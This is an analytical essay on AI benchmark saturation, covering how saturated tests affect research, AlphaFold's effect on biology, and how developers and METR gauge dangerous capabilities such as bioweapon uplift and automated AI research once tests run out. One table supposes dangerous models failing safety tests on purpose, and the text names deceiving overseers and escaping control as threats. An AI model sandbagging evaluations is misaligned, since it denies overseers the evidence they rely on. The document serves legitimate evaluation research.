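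The influence of revenue is plausible but harder to demonstrate. OpenAI's announcement puts its results on computer use and professional work ahead of the academic ones, which fits a company selling to businesses. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that Anthropic's Claude models have consistently done better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general ability would predict. Software developers are among Anthropic's most important customers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks by 166 to 164 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software. This pattern could come from customers' demands or from the two research teams' different strengths.

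Companies still use public tests in advertising. The first paragraph of the GPT-6 Astra announcement, for example, promotes the model as having saturated three of them. Private tests, purchased environments and paying customers probably influence daily decisions more, but the companies do not publish enough to show how much each one matters.

### Did the work pause?

Capability research continued after each of the six tests reached its end point. Each successor in the table came out before its predecessor's end point, by one month for GLUE and by about eight for Tier 4, so researchers always had a newer test to use. GPT-3 appeared about a year after a model passed the human baseline on GLUE. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, two months after the tie on MMLU. After OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, scores on other software tests kept rising. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests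 work at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%.

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence, because progress there no longer depends on anyone's test. Less than a month after Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had posed to the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions, and that each took about three hours of the computing available to ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the company's internal models.

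The work behind these results must have begun before Tier 4 was saturated, so they are not evidence that saturation sped anything up. They do rule out a slowdown in the months that followed, but only at the largest laboratories. Academic researchers who built separate methods for the kinds of task in GLUE probably had to change subject as general models overtook them, and a laboratory's scores would not reflect that. Among mathematicians, the use of AI spread to ordinary research before the last Tier 4 problem was solved. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

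## What surveys of thousands of benchmarks show about where research goes

Chess, ImageNet, Go and the best-known language tests attracted unusual attention, so surveys of hundreds or thousands of benchmarks give a better idea of what usually happens to a test. But these surveys mostly contain scores, with little about what researchers did next. Better evidence on that comes from biology, where economists have tracked scientists' work since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 met the main test of protein-structure prediction in 2020.

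### Three shapes of progress

Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks, covering 947 tasks in computer vision and language, from Papers With Code, a website that gathered scores from published papers. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. To compare how scores changed over time, they kept only score histories with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. There are more curves than benchmarks because researchers may score one benchmark in several ways.

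They rescaled every curve to run from 0 at its first record to 1 at its last, and put the curves on a common time scale. Then they sorted them with a self-organising map, a kind of neural network that stores a few model curves. Each training step picks a real curve, finds the model curve most like it and moves that model curve slightly closer to it. After 50,000 steps, each model curve represents a group of real ones.

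| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then almost flat | 378 | 35% |
| Almost flat, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

The rescaling makes different measures comparable but removes information about how high the scores were. A test on which the best system got stuck at 40% has the same curve as one stuck at 99%, so the 378 flat curves mix saturation with stagnation. Ott and colleagues suggest that a curve may be flat because the test reached its ceiling, methods stopped improving, or researchers lost interest. In the last case, researchers leaving caused the plateau, not the reverse. The 241 curves that jumped late would have looked much like the flat ones just before the jump, so a flat curve may still rise.

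To find out when progress came, Ott and colleagues calculated how much each new record contributed to a benchmark's total gain:

r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

If the record on a benchmark went from 60 to 70, 72 and 80, the three gains contributed 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 of the total improvement. For language tasks, the contributions were modest until 2018, and the large ones cluster slightly around 2018 and 2019, when models trained on large amounts of text arrived.

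From 2019, researchers stopped setting new records on many language benchmarks, about equally across types of task. But they kept setting records on some benchmarks for every established language task, including question answering. Fewer new language benchmarks appeared in 2020, and these concentrated on inference and reasoning, probably because models had improved there. This suggests that work on a problem doesn't end when researchers stop setting records on one of its benchmarks.

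The map is still a weak test of whether work slowed. One new record on any benchmark is enough for a task to count as active, even if most of its researchers have left. Tasks with very few results do not appear on the map, so it would miss a problem that people tried briefly and dropped. The data also end before the release of ChatGPT, which may have changed what language researchers work on more than any benchmark did.

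Few benchmarks disappeared before 2020, but disappearances then rose to a peak in 2021. Ott and colleagues counted a benchmark as disbanded from the year of its last result. A benchmark that gets a new result every two years would therefore look abandoned if the data ended between results, and they accept that the cutoff probably explains part of the peak.

Gaps in the website's coverage would have the same effect. Ott and colleagues read a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets and found that 14 reported a new best result. That rate implies about 290 such papers in total, and Papers With Code included 95 of them, about a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true coverage could be from about a fifth to a half.

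### Who makes the jumps, and on whose data

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. They grouped researchers and institutions into communities based on more than shared authorship. Communities that spanned several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on a benchmark over time were the most likely to improve the best score. According to *AI research* (2021), a summary by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which co-published the study, having a company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook in the community also raised the chances.

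Persistence may matter partly because a group that submits ten results has more chances to set a record than a group that submits one. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn against extending their findings beyond the 25 benchmarks, which they chose for their popularity. The Joint Research Centre describes the pattern as "challenge-solve-and-replace", in which research on one benchmark shapes the next one.

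Research also relies heavily on datasets from a few institutions. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, counted 43,140 uses of datasets in machine-learning papers and found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half. They assigned each dataset to its last author's institution, so a dataset built by several universities counts for only one of them.

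They measured concentration within each task using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If papers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, there are n datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiplied the Gini coefficient by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. A task with four datasets that papers used 7, 1, 1 and 1 times has a corrected coefficient of 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for task size and age, Koch and colleagues found that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020.

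Researchers often used datasets built for other tasks, which accounted for 57.8% of dataset uses in the median task. ImageNet, for example, became a regular test for image generation, where only 7.5% of papers used a dataset made for generating images. Because researchers can reuse old benchmarks, a list of new ones may not show when they move to a new problem.

In the median language task, researchers used tests borrowed from other tasks only 27.4% of the time, and concentration rose more slowly or not at all, depending on the statistical model. Language researchers more often built new tests for their own tasks, which fits how quickly SuperGLUE and MMLU followed GLUE.

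Koch and colleagues suggest that a few wealthy institutions may shape the field's agenda through the datasets they build. In face recognition, four of the eight main datasets were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and those four accounted for a third of uses. But they acknowledge that they did not test whether this changed the questions researchers asked. Some concentration may also be healthy, since researchers can compare methods only if they use the same test.

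### Age, size and secrecy

Akhtar and colleagues used their saturation index to look for features associated with saturation. They took candidate benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, kept those that appeared in at least five reports, and added others to cover more types of test. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the final set, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

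Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions were more saturated. Age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors in a statistical model that also included features such as answer format, number of languages and who wrote the questions. The effect of size comes partly from the saturation index itself, which treats the same gap between AI models as more meaningful on a longer test. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the index is 0.95 for a test with 400 questions and 0.61 for one with 40,000. Adding questions does help separate models with close scores, but the data are not enough to determine how much of the association between size and saturation is due to the formula.

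Older benchmarks were modestly more likely to be saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. On its own, the age trend is not statistically significant. The selection of benchmarks may have weakened it, since a test that saturated in 2019 and then disappeared from developers' reports was less likely to enter the sample.

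Akhtar and colleagues also concluded that keeping the questions private does not prevent saturation, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a large benefit. Even if privacy halved the risk of saturation, from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age, which fits Greg Burnham's explanation for why GPQA lasted as long as it did.

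The study compares benchmarks at one moment and does not follow any of them over time. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the age trend to years of optimising models against the same questions, but acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause.

### Why none of this shows that saturation moves people

Even a perfect record of when tests saturated and when researchers left them would not show that saturation caused them to leave. Better methods can cause both. The language models that saturated GLUE in 2019 also made it practical to work on generating long texts, so a researcher might have changed subject for the new opportunity rather than because GLUE was saturated. Cheaper computing can also cause both, by raising scores on an old test and making more expensive problems affordable. Commercial demand can draw people to a new subject just as the old test is saturating.

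A convincing study would need a comparison group. It could follow the authors who published on a test's subject for several years before and after saturation, and do the same for authors in a matched field that used similar methods and hardware but whose test still had room for improvement. The estimate is

effect = (after − before, saturated field) − (after − before, matched field)

Suppose the share of papers that authors write on their old subject falls from 70% to 50% in the saturated field and from 70% to 60% in the matched one. New methods and cheaper chips presumably affected both fields, so saturation would account for the extra 10-point drop. This comparison, called a difference-in-differences design, assumes that the two fields would have followed parallel trends without saturation. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the fields' trends in the years before saturation.

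The study would have to set the date of saturation by a rule about scores, because choosing the date after looking at when researchers left would almost guarantee an apparent effect. It would also need many pairs of fields, since even thousands of authors in one field provide only one case of a benchmark saturating. Researchers who moved from the saturated field to the matched one would distort the comparison.

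Differences in test size could help separate the effects of saturation from those of commercial demand. A field whose main test happens to have 200 questions will lose the ability to rank its best models sooner than a field whose test has 20,000. As long as test size is not otherwise connected to why people change subject, it would provide differences in saturation dates that do not depend on commercial interest. Much of the data exists, because Papers With Code linked scores to papers and the papers name their authors.

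### Protein structures after CASP

The closest real example is CASP, the protein-structure contest that DeepMind entered with AlphaFold. Its score averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that the winners' average score in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures, rarely exceeded 40 until 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. The contest's founder, John Moult, said the problem was "in some sense" solved. In July 2021 DeepMind released its code and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it had published more than 200 million.

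Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that biologists deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate did not fall after free predictions were released, even though measuring one structure in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists were still collecting new data, not just finishing old projects, since more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after July 2021.

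Biologists changed how they worked. In the most common laboratory method, they fire X-rays at protein crystals and reconstruct the protein's shape from the pattern the X-rays make, which is easier if they can start from a similar known structure. Before AlphaFold 2, they used such a starting structure about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close relative of known structure than for proteins with one. The gap later fell below ten points, and eventually more than half of the new structures of proteins without such a relative began from an AlphaFold prediction.

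Hill and Stein suggest two reasons why the experiments continued. Tenured specialists may prefer the work they trained for. Predictions also leave gaps, because AlphaFold usually predicts one default shape, but a protein can change shape when it binds to a drug or another protein. Another team found that about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully out of position. Experimental structures kept appearing in top journals at the old rate, which suggests that other scientists still valued them.

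### Did biologists turn to less familiar proteins?

To study the effect on other biology, Hill and Stein used 546,646 proteins from a curated database, with the papers that its curators had linked to each one. Only about 8% of the database's proteins had a measured structure before the release. AlphaFold added little for those and a great deal for the rest, so the solved proteins serve as a comparison group. In simplified form, the model is

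expected papers = exp(α + λU + τA + κUA)

where U is 1 for unsolved proteins, A is 1 after the release, and the other letters are numbers the model estimates. The growth in papers about unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones, is e^κ − 1. One of the estimates of κ is 0.201, which gives 22%. The exponential matters because solved proteins started with about 9 to 18 times as many papers on average. It would be unreasonable to expect both groups to gain the same number of papers without AlphaFold, but they might plausibly have grown at the same rate.

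Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied the experiments themselves, using 530,495 proteins. They compared proteins by the share of their amino acids that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* examines whether work on unfamiliar proteins became more common, using 245,396 structures and 248,191 later papers. The table compares that study's results with those of the other two.

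| Study | What it measures | Change after July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | structures deposited | none |
| Hill and Stein | other papers on unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones | up 16–25% overall, 35–40% by 2024 |
| Hill and Stein | early drug tests on unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones | no clear change |
| Mohnen and Gans | all deposits for fully covered proteins | up 41% |
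| Mohnen and Gans | further deposits for proteins already in the archive | up 64% |
| Mohnen and Gans | first deposits for unsolved proteins | no rise |
| *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* | study of novel proteins | long decline halted |

Hill and Stein have good evidence that the broader research shifted. The two groups followed similar trends before the release. A separate comparison of very short proteins that AlphaFold skipped with slightly longer ones also suggests a shift, but its estimate is extremely imprecise.

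Citation data provide weaker support for an AlphaFold effect. If a 35% gap consisted entirely of extra papers on unsolved proteins, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on those proteins would exist because of AlphaFold. Yet only about 2% of protein papers that year cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. Papers on unsolved proteins cited them about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which supports a link, and many users probably did not cite the tool. But the gap is relative, so slower growth in work on solved proteins could also account for part of it.

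The evidence on experiments conflicts. The 41% rise that Mohnen and Gans report is compatible with a flat total if biologists moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. That shift should have raised AlphaFold's average confidence in the deposited proteins, but Hill and Stein found that it fell by about one point. They also cite a 2026 study by Qian that found structural biologists were moving away from the best-predicted proteins.

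Mohnen and Gans acknowledge that AlphaFold's coverage is not random. It tends to do better on proteins that scientists already know more about, and interest in those might have grown anyway. Their analysis allows proteins with different histories to follow different trends after the release, which reduces the problem but can correct only for the differences they measured.

Researchers also disagree about who benefited from AlphaFold. In *AI-qualizing Science*, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) conclude from shares of papers in top journals that it helped researchers at lower-ranked universities. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu, which found that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the tool and that the citation gap between more and less cited researchers widened.

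### The people whose test it was

These studies measure the effect of a tool that became available eight months after CASP's 2020 result. Any change in research during those months would in principle reflect the news that the test had been met, but even an immediate change of direction would have been hard to see because the median gap between collecting data and depositing a structure is 11 months. AlphaFold 2 also made its breakthrough and came close to the test's practical ceiling in the same contest, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

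Most of the biologists in these studies never competed at CASP. They measured or used protein structures, while CASP tested software that other people wrote. The prediction specialists are more like researchers working on an AI benchmark. The title of *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a first-hand account of the 2020 conference, includes the remark "It feels like one's child has left home."

Hill and Stein mention a 2024 study of prediction laboratories by Gabriel Cavalli, which found that those led by life scientists responded to the first AlphaFold by hiring more computer scientists. These laboratories stayed with the problem, but they were responding to the 2018 result, when the best average score was still around 60, far short of meeting the test.

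## Forecasting dangerous capabilities when the tests run out

AI safety researchers want to know when AI systems will gain alignment-relevant capabilities, which are abilities that could help them cause severe harm or escape human control, such as automating AI research, attacking computer systems and deceiving their overseers. Developers rely partly on test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a saturated test can leave them unable to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one.

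### How a ceiling hides progress

A standard formula from educational testing gives each AI model a skill and each question a difficulty. The chance of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

When a model's skill equals a question's difficulty, its chance of a right answer is one half. Each extra unit of skill multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives the expected scores of three successive models, each one unit more skilled than the last, on three tests.

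| Skill | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 4 | Test of difficulty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 0.7% |

The improvement is the same each time, but it is obvious only on the middle test. With 100 questions, the step from 50% to 73% is about 3.5 times its standard error. On the easy test, the step from 98% to 99% is 1.1 percentage points before rounding, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce or reverse it. The easy test would need about 760 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors, or about 4,000 if 5% of its official answers were wrong.

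A test that is far too hard also hides progress. The last column stays near zero for all three models, but a model with skill 8 would score 12% on that test, and one with skill 12 would score 88%. Steady progress can therefore look like a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump. Someone watching only the easy test would see a plateau at the same time.

The formula assumes that skill comes in equal units, which nobody has established for real AI systems. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same increase. The example shows that a ceiling can hide large gains, but nobody can tell from a saturated test alone how large the hidden gains are.

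### Forecasts against outcomes

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. One was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. Forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so nearly all the progress forecasters had expected over four years came in the first year.

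Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also beat the forecasts. The contest's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains part of the error. Even so, one forecaster estimated a 90% chance that, without that limit, the MATH result would have exceeded the top 5% of their range. Forecasters also had only a few published MATH results to extrapolate from. AI did worse than expected on only one benchmark, which tested how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures. That is closer to a safety property than what the other benchmarks measured.

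A larger tournament in 2022 repeated the pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability two groups gave to the scores that models later achieved. One group was superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The benchmarks included QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

| Benchmark | Specialists | Superforecasters |
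|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Events that a good forecaster gives a 9% chance sometimes happen. Three errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but weaker than three independent errors would be, because the same general models raised all three scores. The specialists forecast more accurately but still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

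Forecasts can also go wrong through the wording of the question. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks about a single system that meets four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award.
- It scores at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas.
- It scores in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams.
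- It explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

In August 2025 the question was still open, and the combined estimate of about 1,700 forecasters was 10 November 2027. That date depends partly on things that have little to do with AI's abilities. The Loebner contest has ended, and models that learn from much of the internet have probably seen more than ten SAT exams. A far more capable system might fail to settle the question only because nobody has a reason to run it on an old video game. The date is therefore a forecast of both general AI and whether anyone will run the tests from 2020.

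### Tests meant to rule out danger

Several developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Many of the tests they use to decide whether a model has reached that level are rule-out tests, which set a task easier than causing the harm itself. Developers take failure as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but they learn much less from a pass, since a harmless model might pass too.

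Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The table shows how a test result should change that estimate in three situations.

| Situation | Dangerous models that fail | Harmless models that fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test | 5% | 80% | 0.7% | 35% |
| Saturated test | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| New test, but dangerous models often fail on purpose | 50% | 80% | 6% | 22% |

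When a rule-out test is new, failing it is strong evidence that a model is not dangerous. Once the test is saturated, and harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones, neither a pass nor a fail changes the developer's estimate of the danger.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on influence campaigns, using a version of the model without its usual refusals. In the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic says this version scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic also says the test appears saturated and relies on simulation. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model could manipulate real people.

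Anthropic has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. CB-1 covers help with known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 covers giving a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to make a new kind. Anthropic has treated its recent leading models as reaching CB-1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

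The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came largely from trials in which experts worked with the model for up to 16 hours on two harmless stand-in problems. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, graders estimated that the experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants on one problem and 14 of 16 on the other said they could not have finished in the time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

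Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but he doubts the method because each model does a little better than the last and Anthropic never says which number would have crossed the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, causing a sudden change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The formula at the start of this section partly supports him, because steady gains can turn into a rapid rise in success on a hard task. Unlike benchmark scores, estimates of time saved in expert trials have no fixed maximum, but they depend on participants and graders guessing how long the work would have taken without the model.

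When developers cannot rule out a danger, they sometimes act as if it were present. gentic.news, a website that covers AI, notes that Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 while unsure whether the model had reached the relevant threshold. The website also argues that gaps in measurement make developers more likely to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold, because a positive finding needs evidence that the tests can no longer provide. It proposes intermediate warning levels that would prompt caution earlier. Anthropic's practice partly answers the objection about bias, since the company added safeguards aimed at the CB-2 threshold while saying that its models fall short of it.

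OpenAI took a similar step for cyber attacks. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the "High" level in its framework because it could not rule the possibility out, although it had no definitive evidence. GPT-6 Astra has since got full marks on the original ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks. Anthropic controls access instead. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cyber security and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

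### Automated AI research: when staff judgement replaces the test

Rule-out tests have run out most clearly for automated AI research, where a model could speed up the development of its successors. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat the best human results on every task in Anthropic's suite, which had become saturated. On one task, speeding up a piece of code, its best result was a 399-fold gain, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6 and 252-fold for the older Opus 4.5.

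Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its research staff, especially senior ones, though it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It accepted that capabilities had risen faster than the earlier trend but attributed this to advances by human researchers. The decision now rested on the company's judgement about its own work rather than on a score that outsiders could in principle check.

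METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then got unusual access to test such a judgement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

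The findings were less reassuring than Anthropic's own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two positions are compatible, since a model can cross such a threshold without being dangerous yet, but they suggest that the threshold gave less warning than its name implies.

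Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled the argument.

The disagreement continued with Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) found it substantially better than its predecessor at tasks whose results a computer can check, based mainly on how well it sped up the training of a small language model and on what Anthropic's staff told the evaluators. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not met the company's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz disputes that decision, citing METR's estimate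 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

### High test scores and 153 novices

In biology, scores on written tests can be compared directly with help in practice. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The test does not measure whether a model can turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, though the result alone might suggest that it can.

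Hong and colleagues tested something close to that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference, about four people versus five, was not significant.

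So few people finished, though, that the main comparison could not have detected moderate help. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI assistance raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with mild harm, no effect or a substantial benefit. They are still strong evidence against the idea that a model scoring twice as high as experts would make success common among novices.

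The likely reason is that written questions don't test handling equipment, noticing mistakes or repeating steps, which take up much of the work. The trial's results also go out of date. They appeared in February 2026, half a year after the last participant finished, and by then developers had released several stronger models. A study of novices cannot settle the CB-2 question, since that threshold concerns skilled teams. But the trial shows that a saturated written test may be a poor measure of how much practical help a model gives, and that measuring that help requires a slow and expensive experiment.

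### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure tries to avoid a maximum score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. People first do each task while METR records how long they take. The AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

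p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from the ceiling example, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of ten-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is ten hours.

A scale in hours has no upper limit, but the tasks used to estimate a model's place on it limit how high the estimate can reliably go. METR (2026) acknowledged in January 2026 that its suite had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. The estimates then became very imprecise, because the task length at which success falls to one half lay beyond most of the data.

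| Model | When | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | about 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | |

The figures for the two Opus models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the Mythos estimate comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The latest figure is from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which also reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. METR had by then added much longer tasks. In the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that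 the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Long tasks are the main difficulty. Paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one is expensive, so METR estimates some human completion times instead of measuring them. Ajeya Cotra of METR raises a deeper problem. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but people usually split a year-long software project into pieces that colleagues do in parallel. If an AI agent can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of agents might manage projects of almost any size, and "a year of work" would no longer be a distinct level of difficulty.

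Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a constant doubling time does not have to mean constant progress.

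*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the timings could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Growth rates are therefore more trustworthy than levels, although they could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which the analysis could not test.

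The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in the November update that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

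*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with the figures OpenAI and Google report from AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These horizons were inferred from other benchmark scores, not measured directly by METR. The gap is still too large to ignore, and the messiness of real work probably accounts for much of it. Where internal data exist, they are a better guide to when AI will change how a laboratory operates.

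### Measuring research by its output

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good AI research experiments. On eight open-ended tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, which separated the quality of the choices from the quality of the code. The paper compared how much experimental computing each participant needed. Measured against the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

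TasteVal does not saturate at human level, because its efficiency ratio can keep rising after a model overtakes people. In practice, the ratio is limited by the size of the smallest experiment that reveals the answer. TasteVal also has only eight tasks, and success on them might not carry over to choosing which problem to work on.

The apparent conflict between TasteVal and METR's finding that models are bad at judgement may come from how the tasks are scored. TasteVal scores experiments by their results, whereas METR's staff decided whether a proposed evaluation was useful to them. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer and developers can train on the result. Research includes both work that a computer can easily check and work that people have to judge, and neither study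 measures the proportion.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own records to estimate that proportion: Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, so the company has an interest in both the work and its rating. The share also cannot exceed 100%, so this measure could saturate within months even if research kept getting faster.

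Claude's share of the work is also an imperfect guide to research speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the remaining 74% at the same speed as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is higher, and it used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale and which researchers can extend with harder tests. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on that index since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

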